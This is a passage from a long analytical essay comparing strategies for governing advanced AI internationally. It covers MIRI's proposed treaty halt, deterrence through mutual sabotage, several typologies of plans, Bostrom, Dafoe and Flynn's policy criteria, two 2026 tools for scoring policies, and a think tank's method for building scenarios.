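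The draft therefore bans research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to accept. Scher and colleagues don't like it either, but they argue that a halt would fail without it.

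They also admit to other weaknesses:

- The treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, and inspections could expose secrets.
- A government could abuse the new powers of surveillance. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.
- The chips would still exist, so a country that left the treaty could restart quickly.
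- Some methods improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which limits on training don't catch.
- If somebody had already trained a model that could automate AI research, governments would have to control how people used it as well, and that would take more invasive measures.

Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but most of these problems get worse with delay. Scher and colleagues also conceded that the political will didn't exist, and suggested starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

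### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known case for mutual sabotage is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They begin by rejecting three existing strategies. They say a hands-off approach, with no restrictions on developers, chips or models, would arm terrorists. They expect a voluntary moratorium to collapse because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of cheating. They think seeking a monopoly through an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke China, which could find the site by satellite and attack it.

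Hendrycks and colleagues' own "Multipolar Strategy" has three parts. States compete in ordinary ways, such as by making their own chips. They cooperate to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. They also deter one another from trying to seize a monopoly, through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a term modeled on nuclear mutual assured destruction.

A state that feared a rival's project could start with espionage. It could then secretly corrupt the AI's training, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power, bomb the building, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The rival would struggle to protect itself. Building a large data centre underground takes three to five times as long, could raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and doesn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that this kind of deterrence is already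 the default, whether or not governments recognise it.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that deterrence through threats of sabotage is unlikely to stay stable without help. It recommends that states make clear which acts would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, improve their cyberattacks so they don't have to use missiles, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless chatbot service by mistake.

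The comparison with nuclear weapons is useful but imperfect. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, whereas an AI project becomes threatening gradually and partly in secret, so the two sides may disagree about whether a project has reached that point. The punishment is also milder, since a country that loses a data centre can try again. This makes the threat of punishment more believable but probably less frightening.

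MAIM and the halt are more similar than they appear. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the fear of sabotage will push states towards verification and even a joint off switch. Barnett and Scher think that a stable system of sabotage would need so much mutual monitoring that it might come to resemble their own off switch. The treaty also ultimately relies on coercion, starting with sanctions and leaving room for stronger action against a country that builds superintelligence anyway. The main disagreement is about order, since MIRI wants states to reach an agreement and then back it with force, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of force to bring states to an agreement.

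### Three more ways to make a list

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, come closest to a typology in the strict sense. They ask who enforces the rules (private bodies, states or an international organisation) and at what stage (development, spread or use). This gives nine cells, such as "states, spread", which contains export controls. Private bodies can't restrain governments that want military power, and national standards fail if countries can gain by cutting corners, so for military AI they find only four options viable:

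- Non-proliferation, which they call NPT+ after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few great powers keep the technology, agree on how to use it and stop others from getting it.
- Verified limits on development, which either states or an international agency could enforce.
- An international monopoly, in which one shared organisation controls the most advanced AI.
- Hegemony, in which one country or company simply gets too far ahead to catch.

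They consider it too early to choose among the first three. Non-proliferation has the strongest precedent, but it is enough only if the temptation to take risks fades as AI improves. If each improvement makes the next one more tempting, a small group of builders could still cause a disaster. The precedent for the international monopoly is a failed 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity, including uranium mines, under an international authority. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* revives the idea with a gentler model, Intelsat, through which countries jointly owned communications satellites.

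In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI while people and governments worldwide buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop an unsafe product, but would promise not to seize the companies. China, for instance, might own shares up to a limit such as 20 per cent, and would have less reason to race or sabotage because it would share in the profits.

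Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, owned equal shares of a project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be about 1 − 0.042, or 0.96. For shares in companies worldwide, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. The calculation is sound, but it is more convincing about money than about power, because in Bostrom's own example some shares carry a thousand votes each and go to founders and other key parties.

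Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, pays the most attention to the conditions under which each plan would work:

- Dominance: one power gets far ahead and uses the time to make AI safe. It needs a large lead or AI that is easy to control, and its secrets must not leak.
- Relinquishment: everyone pauses. There must be clear warning signs, and progress has to be slow enough for people to react but fast enough for them to notice.
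- Immunization: AI spreads widely while society builds up its defences, which have to improve faster than the means of attack.
- Standardization: several countries build AI under common rules and inspections. No uncooperative country can be far ahead, and the penalties must still work if one country's AI suddenly improves.
- Coproduction: a coalition builds AI together. It needs time to form, and security that so many partners can afford.

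Some of these conditions conflict, because dominance works best if the technology spreads slowly and immunization works best if it spreads quickly. Parikh's list therefore partly matches policy options to scenarios. He warns that the plans aren't mutually exclusive, since a pause could lead to shared standards.

### The same choices side by side

The names make these plans hard to compare. The table below sorts them by who builds the most advanced AI, how many builders there are, how fast they develop it, and what holds the arrangement together. Similar plans are next to each other.

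| Plan | Who builds | How many | Pace | Enforced how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: off switch and halt | Nobody | None | Stopped, perhaps for decades | Treaty, chip tracking, inspection, then sanctions or more |
| Parikh: relinquishment | Nobody | None | Stopped for some years | International verification |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: moratorium | Nobody | None | Stopped now or at a danger threshold | Promises |
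| Emery-Xu and colleagues: verified limits | States and companies | Many | Capped | Inspection by states or an agency |
| Parikh: standardization | Several countries | Several | Within common limits | International inspectors, sanctions |
| MIRI: threat of sabotage | Rival powers | Several | Slow | Spying and sabotage |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: Multipolar Strategy | Rival powers and their companies | Several | Slow near superintelligence, otherwise competitive | Sabotage, chip controls, some inspection |
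| Emery-Xu and colleagues: NPT+ | Great powers | A few | Up to each member | Export controls, norms of use |
| MIRI: US national project | US government | One | Race | Secrecy, export controls, then superior power |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: monopoly | US government, in the main version | One | Race | Emergency powers at home, superior power abroad |
| Parikh: dominance | US government or a US company | One | Race, then caution | Sanctions, threats, shared benefits |
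| Emery-Xu and colleagues: hegemony | Whoever gets ahead | One | Up to the leader | The leader's advantage |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues: international monopoly | International body | One | Up to the body | Control of chips, or a lead nobody can close |
| Parikh: coproduction | Coalition of states | One | Fast enough to stay ahead | Joint ownership |
| Bostrom: one company | Company with worldwide shareholders | One | Fast, subject to regulation | Property law, host government |
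| Bostrom: several companies | Companies with worldwide shareholders | Several | Competitive, subject to regulation | Property law, host government |
| MIRI: light touch | Private companies | Several | Competitive | Light national rules |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: hands-off | Any company | Many | Unlimited | Nothing |
| Parikh: immunization | Companies and states | Many | Little restraint | Defences in place of limits |

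The nineteen entries describe perhaps eight or nine distinct plans. The US national project, the American monopoly and dominance are nearly the same plan, and an American hegemony would be its result. Coproduction is a friendlier name for an international monopoly, and standardization is a version of verified limits.

Different lists also use the same name for different strategies. "Monopoly" means an American project in one list and an international body in another. Hendrycks and colleagues object to a moratorium mostly because it would rely on unverified promises, so their objection has much less force against MIRI's treaty, which includes inspectors and penalties.

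The most surprising pair is light touch and Bostrom's version with several companies, which are almost the same arrangement. Barnett and Scher call light touch extremely unsafe. Bostrom calls his model "basically the status quo" and says he offers it for comparison more than from strong conviction. The assessments differ partly because Bostrom means his model for the period before full superintelligence and compares it with other plans he thinks could happen, while Barnett and Scher ask whether light touch would prevent extinction.

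Some combinations appear on none of the lists. No list includes a plan for several companies to slow down together and inspect one another, although OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training for a time in 2026. The lists omit a single national project that proceeds slowly and gives its rivals the power to stop it, which might frighten them less than a race and would be simpler to run than a joint laboratory. A Chinese national project is also missing as a separate strategy, though it is an obvious possibility and several of the authors fear it. These plans may be bad, but a government that chose from the published lists would not consider them.

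### Plans and beliefs

Some typologies sort what people expect from AI and not what they want to do about it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, work at ControlAI, a campaign group, and Conjecture, an AI company. They find three doctrines among experts:

- Dominance: whoever first builds superintelligence will control it and be able to overpower everyone else.
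- Extinction: humanity will lose control of superintelligence, and will probably die out or lose its power for good.
- Replacement: AI will take over much or nearly all human work, but countries and economies will still function in recognisable ways.

Most of this division depends on whether people expect AI to overturn the existing order and, if they do, whether they think its makers can control it. People who expect no such upheaval belong to the replacement doctrine. Amadori and colleagues admit that many experts hedge between doctrines.

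The three doctrines correspond poorly to the plans they seem to imply, which are a race for the first, a halt for the second and a light touch for the third. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, in which Hendrycks gave 80 per cent in 2023. He nevertheless co-wrote a strategy of deterrence that rejects a voluntary moratorium. Amodei, who put the risk of a civilisational catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, runs a company that builds some of the most advanced AI in the world. A person's plan also depends on what they think other people will do, which the doctrines leave out.

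Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to a similar simplification. They describe a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and will set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

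In Amadori and colleagues' scheme, they would probably count as believers in replacement, together with people who want governments to do very little. But they want institutional reform, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their plan is closest to Parikh's immunization. Sorting people by belief would obscure this difference in plans, while sorting them by plan would obscure their reasons, such as why a general and a pacifist might both support an off switch.

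### The case for gradual governance

People can argue against a halt and still believe that AI is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms-control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers giving up development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Barnett and Scher cite the ban on biological weapons as a partial precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues answer that the great powers already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful, that the ban had no inspections, and that the Soviet Union broke it.

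They also suspect that limits could make a race worse. If one country would otherwise pull far ahead, a cap would keep its rivals close behind, which could leave more competitors each one secret project away from a breakthrough. A country that cheated successfully might become too strong for anyone to punish. Scher and colleagues' treaty has this weakness because it leaves the chips in place.

Early rules often aim at the wrong risks, and gradual governance makes them easier to correct. It can also use existing companies, courts and regulators, which already work, if imperfectly, whereas Bostrom notes that a new international body could take years or decades to set up. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that institutions set the pace of change, there should be time to learn from moderate harms before facing the worst ones, and a decades-long ban would give up a lot for little gain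 in safety.

MIRI replies that this approach works only for mistakes that people survive. An unnecessary halt would delay cures and economic growth, perhaps by decades, but waiting too long to halt could be fatal. The off switch is therefore easier to justify than the halt, because governments could prepare it while still arguing about the danger. But the monitoring it requires would be expensive, and a government could abuse it long before a shutdown was needed.

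### What the United States and China have agreed

Nearly all of these plans depend on what the United States and China will do together. After September's agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel, Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

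These agreements concern communication and use. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, the promise about military decisions is a norm of use, which belongs to non-proliferation more than to verified limits. The reported terms do not limit training, require a count of chips or grant a right of inspection.

The talks are compatible with several strategies. Scher and colleagues could treat them as the confidence-building stage of a halt. Hendrycks and colleagues would value the incident channel because it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Two countries in an all-out race would want the same channel, as the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a hotline while both were building missiles.

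## Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's criteria for policy on superintelligence

A government must decide what it wants before choosing between a halt and a national project. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) offer a typology of goals in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, listing twelve things that a policy should achieve. They assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence will arrive this century, and ask how politics would differ in such a world.

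### Thirteen features and twelve criteria

Bostrom and colleagues look for "special circumstances", meaning features of the approach to superintelligence that are unique to it or unusually strong. From these they derive criteria, which are qualities that policy would need more than it does today. The criteria fall into four groups: efficiency (how much there is to share), allocation (who gets it), population (the creation of new beings) and process (how people make the decisions). Two of the thirteen features lead to the same criterion, continuity.

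| Group | Special feature | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency** | AI could make the world vastly richer and lives much longer | Expeditious progress: safe superintelligence eventually, useful products soon |
| | AI could destroy humanity | AI safety: affordable methods of control, and cautious developers |
| | Failures of cooperation could be catastrophic | Conditional stabilization: a way to impose drastic controls if nothing else would prevent catastrophe |
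| | Change could outrun institutions | Non-turbulence: political order, and institutions that adapt |
| **Allocation** | Everyone bears the risk, including people with no part in the project | Universal benefit: a share of the gains for everyone exposed |
| | Wealth could become almost unlimited | Epsilon-magnanimity: a tiny fraction of resources for many values that are cheap to satisfy |
| | Wealth and power could concentrate or change hands, and nobody knows who will win | Continuity: no needless upheaval, and safety nets for the losers |
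| **Population** | Digital minds might be able to suffer | Mind crime prevention: no mistreatment of such minds |
| | Digital minds could multiply very fast | Population policy: coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| **Process** | The decisions would be unfamiliar, deep and technical | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding |
| | Events could move very fast | Speed and decisiveness |
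| | Familiar principles, such as consent, could stop working | Adaptability: rules and norms that can change |

The strangest criteria concern population. If digital minds had the vote, one of them could copy itself until it had enough votes to win an election. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think a democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let political power go to whoever could afford the most copies.

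Conditional stabilization is the most alarming criterion, because the drastic controls might include intensive global surveillance or a "singleton", a single decision-making body with authority over the whole world. These controls are meant only for cases where catastrophe would otherwise follow. But somebody has to judge when that is the case, and governments would probably have to build the means of control in advance, so the criterion has the same risk of abuse as MIRI's off switch.

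### How two of the criteria follow

The argument for universal benefit starts from the premise that building superintelligence carries some risk of human extinction. Everybody bears this risk, including people who never agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. People who harm others can often compensate them afterwards, but nobody could compensate her if she were dead. Fairness therefore requires that she be compensated for bearing the risk, through a share of the benefits if things go well.

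The last step is the moral one, and Bostrom and colleagues say that it applies only to people who give fairness some weight. They also warn that a general rule of this kind could discourage useful experiments if innovators had to pay for the risks they create but got no reward for the benefits to others. Another limitation is that the girl gets a share of the winnings but is never asked whether she wants to make the bet.

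Epsilon-magnanimity takes its name from the symbol mathematicians use for a very small positive number. Giving $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would have cost $304 trillion, more than twice world output even after adjusting for price differences between countries. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, the same payment would take only 5 per cent of it. That growth requires about six doublings, which would take two centuries at the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled roughly every 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that human-level machine intelligence could bring a doubling every year or even every month.

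In such a rich world, whether a government was generous at all would matter much more than how generous it was. Policy should therefore focus on ensuring that generosity never falls to zero. The same reasoning applies to animals. A planner who cared only a little about their welfare might allow factory farming in a poor country, where it makes meat cheaper, and ban it once the country was rich enough for the extra cost of meat to be trivial. The criterion covers only values that people oppose because of their cost, so it can't settle disputes over political power, where one side's gain is often the other's loss.

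### The vector field

Bostrom and colleagues claim that a person who gives a goal such as equality, safety or speed an emphasis X today should give it a different emphasis, f<sub>Y</sub>(X), in the special circumstances Y. They don't say what X should be. In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount, so that f<sub>Y</sub>(X) = X + c, and everyone's emphasis shifts in the same direction, wherever it started.

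In mathematics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space, as a weather map shows the wind in each place. Here the points are political positions, and the arrows show how the prospect of superintelligence should shift them. The paper describes the directions of these shifts but not their sizes.

Today, an egalitarian might want a large guaranteed income, while a conservative might want none because it would cost too much and people would stop working. Great wealth from AI would weaken the objection about cost, and the objection about work would hardly matter if machines did nearly all of it. Both people should therefore be more favourable to a guaranteed income than they are today. They might still disagree about its size, with the egalitarian wanting equal shares of all AI wealth and the conservative accepting a modest minimum.

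The example works less well if we replace the conservative with a libertarian who thinks taxation is theft. She also opposes a guaranteed income today, but her objection isn't about cost, so abundance gives her no reason to change her mind. The argument about risk might give her one, because a libertarian can believe that people who endanger others without permission owe them something. But that argument would lead her to support a payment from AI developers to the people they endanger, which is different from a welfare state.

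Two people who give equality the same emphasis can therefore need different arrows if their reasons differ. The function has to take a person's whole outlook as its input, and the more outlooks it has to treat separately, the less general it becomes. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this danger, writing that f would be "nothing more than a lookup table" if every ideology needed its own answer.

### Speed against consent

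Suppose an international council learns that a laboratory is about to start a dangerous training run. It could order a shutdown within two days or consult a hundred parliaments, which would take a year. The fast pace of events is a reason to act quickly, while the fact that everyone bears the risk is a reason to ask more people first. Together, these reasons strengthen the case for consultation only if the second outweighs the first, and the council can't work that out just from knowing which option each reason favours.

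Consent is not among the twelve criteria, though speed is. Bostrom and colleagues discuss consent under adaptability, where they imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. A person's agreement would then prove little, and perhaps it should count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. They also suggest that political participation could lose some of its practical value if an AI could work out what people want without asking them. They don't endorse these conclusions.

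A government can meet the criterion of speed and decisiveness without giving up consent by slowing AI down until ordinary decision-making can keep up. But this conflicts with the criterion of expeditious progress. Superintelligence might bring medicine that stops ageing, so an old person could die during a ten-year delay that a young person might gladly accept for a safer system. Slowing down therefore replaces the conflict between fast decisions and consent with one between fast progress and safety, and the criteria don't determine how much weight each should get.

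Knowing which direction is better on each criterion is enough to judge a policy that improves on one criterion without getting worse on another. For example, parliaments could agree in advance to a narrow emergency power that expires after a month. The council could then act quickly and with some consent, but only in emergencies that somebody had foreseen.

Rost, who calls the vector-field paper the closest predecessor to his own work, deals with such conflicts by setting minimum conditions. An AI that governs people must meet all six of his standards, so speed can't make up for a lack of legitimacy. This approach gives clearer answers but is less neutral, because Rost takes most of his standards from democratic and republican thought. He acknowledges the objection that they might automatically rule out any AI whose reasoning people can't follow.

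### Are the features neutral?

Some of the features are predictions that people could accept whatever their values, such as that events will move fast. Others matter only to people with particular moral beliefs. For example, someone convinced that software can't feel anything has no reason to worry about mind crime, however many digital minds there are.

Continuity is probably the least neutral criterion, because it favours those who already have wealth and power. Bostrom and colleagues note that the poor would gain on average if everyone's position were reassigned at random, but add that people who want to help the poor would usually rather reduce inequality than have a few of the poor change places with the rich. That may be true of sympathetic observers, but a country with no AI industry and little money could reasonably prefer upheaval to continuity.

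Bostrom and colleagues also leave out any reason that would set people against each other. If superintelligence gave two countries stronger reasons to attack one another, "attack each other more" would not become a criterion, since neither country would want both to follow it. This exclusion is sensible in a list of advice, but it makes the list a poor guide to what governments will want. For example, the advantage of reaching superintelligence first could lead every government to race for it.

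A reader's notes on the forum LessWrong, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, are mostly favourable, but a commenter raises a similar doubt, that the same facts may matter in almost unrelated ways to someone who cares about material consumption and someone who cares about dignity and relationships. The reader suggests that the allocation and process criteria would suit any technological revolution. If so, they have a wider use than the paper claims, and people can test them against the industrial revolution.

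### Measuring what a policy emphasises

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn left it to others to apply their twelve criteria to real proposals. Two projects from 2026 try to assess AI policies systematically, but neither uses these criteria.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, measure how strongly a policy's text relates to five subjects: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They divide these into 31 items with different weights. Within safety and security, for instance, testing requirements count for 25 per cent and protection of whistleblowers for 10 per cent. Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 experts, most of them American, recruited through their own networks and referrals. The experts commented on the items but found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. One pointed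 out that industrial policy is a tool while the other four are goals, a mixture that a good typology avoids.

The main sample consists of 91 laws, orders and standards, chosen as good examples of their kind. A language model converts passages of about 200 words, and the definition of each item, into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. The instrument then scores each policy on each item by its best-matching passage. Most scores fall between 40 and 65 out of 100. The European Union's AI Act, for example, gets 61 for safety and security and 53 for national security.

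Of the 91 policies, 73 scored highest in the category the researchers had assigned them to. This is weak evidence of agreement with human judgement, because the same policies had helped to shape the items and the study never had people score the policies on the same scale. The errors are concentrated among the 20 policies chosen as models of safety and security, which scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety and security (53.3). Carvão and colleagues attribute this to a real overlap, since both subjects include cybersecurity. They also ran the instrument on 883 other American government documents and spot-checked the results by hand against existing subject tags.

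Six commercial language models often gave more extreme scores to the same items. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 scored antitrust at 100 and industrial policy near zero, while the instrument gave 50 and 39 respectively. A competition lawyer might well find the commercial models' scores more accurate. Carvão and colleagues think the commercial models miss secondary themes, but they don't claim their own method is superior, and they concede that it tends to push scores towards the middle.

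The scores measure only which subjects come up, not whether a provision promotes something, restricts it or creates an exemption from it. A bill to abolish safety audits could therefore score highly on audits.

### Predicting what a policy does

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, test whether language models can predict what happens to a policy and to the people it affects. Their collection has 1,233 laws, rules and other measures. People labelled 679 cases from cited evidence, and a language model labelled another 4,235 records, which the researchers used for training but kept out of the main tests. Le and colleagues found that this model agreed with human coders more on facts it could extract from a text than on matters of interpretation. They then tested predictions on measures from 2024 onwards, with three questions:

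- **Will it pass?** A model that read about the bill scored 0.80, where guessing would score 0.5. Adding the events that led up to the bill raised this to 0.89. But a simple rule that looked only at which jurisdiction the bill came from scored 0.86, so most of the apparent skill may be knowledge that some legislatures pass more bills than others.
- **Whom will it affect?** The model chose from 34 groups, such as regulators and chipmakers. It scored only 0.39 on a scale where 1 means finding every affected group without naming any others. A small model trained on past cases reached 0.62.
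- **Will it help or harm them?** Told which groups were affected, a single model scored 0.77 out of 1. When separate AI agents each played one group, the score fell to 0.65, and three rounds of discussion among them raised it only to 0.70.

Le and colleagues mainly used GPT-3.5, a very old model by 2026 standards, because its training data was supposed to end in September 2021 and so exclude the outcomes. When they checked, it still got four of six facts right about events from 2023 or later, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six right. A better model may predict more accurately, but its training data is also more likely to include what happened to past laws. A fairer test will be possible after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when Le and colleagues can check 68 predictions they have saved about bills still pending.

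Even a correct prediction of who gains and who loses doesn't show whether a policy is good. The benchmark records Intel as harmed by the CHIPS and Science Act, an American law that subsidised chip factories, because the government later turned Intel's grants into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. Some people would count the rescue of a struggling company as help. Le and colleagues also add up the pluses and minuses by subject, which gives the Act −3 for its economic effects, mainly because rival countries responded with their own subsidies. The sum gives a small loss the same weight as an enormous gain, so it has the same weakness as the vector field.

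### What a language model's score can show

A language model can read hundreds of bills by the same method, which no ministry has the staff to do. Officials can use its scores to find subjects or groups that a bill overlooks, and then check the text themselves. GPS-Bench gives some evidence of how often such predictions are right, but all of it comes from ordinary laws about ordinary technology. Companies and governments may respond differently to a law about superintelligence.

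A score can't determine how much weight each criterion should have. Carvão and colleagues say that their weights are value judgements, and they have published their code so that others can change them. Someone could replace their five subjects with Bostrom and colleagues' twelve criteria and find out which proposals mention compensation for people exposed to risk. The user would still have to decide how much compensation is worth a year's delay, and to read each proposal to see whether it supports or opposes a criterion. For example, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty could score highly for expeditious progress because it discusses AI progress at length, even though it aims to stop that progress.

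## The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions

Lists of instruments, strategies and goals can fill the rows of a table of options by scenarios, but choosing the scenarios for the columns needs a separate method. A team that writes three or four stories about the future can easily miss an important one, because people tend to imagine the futures they already talk about. Morphological analysis is meant to prevent this. Analysts list the uncertain factors, write out every combination of their values and remove the combinations that make no sense. The remaining combinations should include futures that nobody would have thought of otherwise.

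The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used this method for the AI scenarios it published in July 2025. Norwegian planners had already used it for security policy, and the British government chose it for its own AI scenarios for 2030. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre's scenarios in full. The Centre also published an account of how it chose them, detailed enough for outsiders to check much of the work.

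### From 25 factors to 512 futures

The researchers began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. They cut the list to nine by looking for factors in the middle of the chain of cause and effect. They considered a public backlash too far upstream, for example, because it matters mainly by making other things, such as an international agreement, more likely. Job losses were too far downstream, because they depend on what AI can do. The researchers also wanted the nine to be as independent of one another as possible.

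They then turned each factor into a yes-or-no question.

| Question | What counts as yes |
|---|---|
| **Useful agents?** | AI agents reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| **Automated AI research?** | Agents could make all of AI research and development at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
| **Guardrails against misuse?** | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent misuse on a huge scale, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage |
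| **Scalable alignment?** | Someone knows how to make AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work accurately |
| **Narrow American lead?** | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| **Clear front-runner?** | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| **Powerful open models?** | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
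| **Escalating rivalry?** | The American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| **Multilateral agreement?** | At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, make a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced AI |

Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. Three possible answers to each question would have given 3⁹, or 19,683, which is a good practical reason to stick to yes and no. But yes-or-no answers lose detail. For example, a lead of eleven months doesn't make a developer a clear front-runner, while a lead of thirteen months counts the same as a lead of five years.

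None of the nine questions is about whether anyone builds superintelligence. The question about automated research comes closest, since such research could quickly lead to superintelligence. The Centre's original list included a jump from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month, but the researchers classed it as upstream because they thought it mostly affected the chance of misalignment.

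### Which futures the Centre removed

The researchers next discarded combinations that they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They didn't have to read all 512, because a pair of answers that can't go together rules out every combination that contains it. The Centre lists four exclusions:

- **No automated research and no scalable alignment.** Without automated research, the researchers expect AI to be less capable, so alignment matters less.
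- **A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, with no agreement.** They think these can't all be true while separate companies lead AI development.
- **Powerful open models without large-scale misuse.** They consider this possible but less relevant to policy.
- **Escalating rivalry without automated research.** They doubt that AI would become a national security priority without very rapid progress.

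The Centre doesn't say how many futures these rules leave, but anyone can work it out, because the nine questions fall into four groups that no rule connects:

- Automated research, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations. With automated research, the other two can take any value, which gives four. Without it, alignment must be solved and rivalry absent, which gives one more. That makes 5.
- The front-runner, the narrow lead and the agreement have eight combinations, and the rules forbid one. That leaves 7.
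- Open models and guardrails have four combinations, and the rules forbid one. That leaves 3.
- No rule mentions useful agents, so both answers remain. That leaves 2.

The total, calculated from the published rules, is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. This is not the Centre's own figure, and the true number is lower if the researchers also applied unlisted rules.

In 84 of the 210 futures, AI can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do a six-step task from an ordinary office job, which is very odd. A rule against this combination would have left 126 futures. Another oddity is that somebody has solved alignment in every remaining future without automated research. If alignment matters less when AI is weak, analysts can reasonably ignore the alignment question in those futures, but that doesn't justify assuming the answer is yes.

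The Centre defines a narrow American lead as less than a year, but mistakenly explains the rule about front-runners as if it meant at least a year. By the original definition, an American front-runner contradicts a narrow American lead, but a Chinese front-runner might not, because an American company that has fallen behind is also "less than 1 year ahead". Read literally, the rule therefore removes every future in which a Chinese developer has a clear lead and there is no agreement, and Western governments might badly want to plan for those.

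The rule about rivalry is doubtful too. Governments can race towards a technology before it works. For example, the Manhattan Project began before anyone had achieved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

The exclusion of harmless open models is probably the most damaging, and its wording doesn't match its stated pairing. The wording rules out powerful open models without large-scale misuse, while the pairing rules out powerful open models with guardrails that fail, which is nearly the opposite. The researchers probably meant the wording, since hackers misuse a powerful open model in one of the published stories. Either version leaves 210 futures, but not the same ones. Neither fits perfectly, because the guardrails question is about closed models.

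Read literally, the rule removes futures that the researchers don't consider unlikely. Suppose a minister uses the map to test a ban on publishing powerful models. In every remaining future where powerful models are published, people misuse them on a large scale, so the ban looks useful wherever it makes a difference. The rule has removed the futures in which the ban would have destroyed something valuable without any benefit. The ban can then appear robust even though its value depends on which future occurs.

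Uneven exclusions also make the share of futures with a given feature a poor guide to that feature's likelihood. Automated research occurs in half of the original 512 futures but in 168 of the remaining 210, or 80 per cent, because the rules mostly removed futures without it. The Centre considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, so that policymakers would take each one seriously.

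### Five scenarios and ten endings

The rules removed a little over half of the combinations. The Centre's researchers used their judgement to group the rest into about ten stories, or roughly 21 combinations per story. They started with situations they felt they had to include, such as a conflict between the United States and China with automated research, a narrow American lead and no agreement. They then merged variants if the differences in their other answers wouldn't change what the story meant for decisions.

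If the conflict also requires an escalating rivalry, 12 of the 210 combinations fit that story. In six of them, somebody knows how to align very capable AI, and in the other six nobody does. Treating all 12 as one story hides a difference that matters for superintelligence, because the winner of the race controls the AI it has built if it has a method of alignment, but perhaps nobody controls that AI otherwise.

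The Centre then revised the drafts in response to comments from 20 experts. It borrowed this step from the Delphi method, in which experts give their views in several rounds and can revise them in between. It invited people from academia, civil society and government, and excluded anyone with direct ties to industry. The researchers had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some feedback suggested a long, hostile stalemate, so the published scenario has both endings. Strong Chinese open models, such as DeepSeek's, led the Centre to add an ending to another scenario.

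The final set has five scenarios with two endings each:

- **Plateau.** Developers run short of good data, and progress stalls. AI becomes cheap, modest and widely shared, or hackers strip the safeguards from an open model and cause a wave of cyberattacks.
- **Big AI.** A few American companies dominate with capable agents that still need human oversight. The economy grows while workers lose out, or the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.
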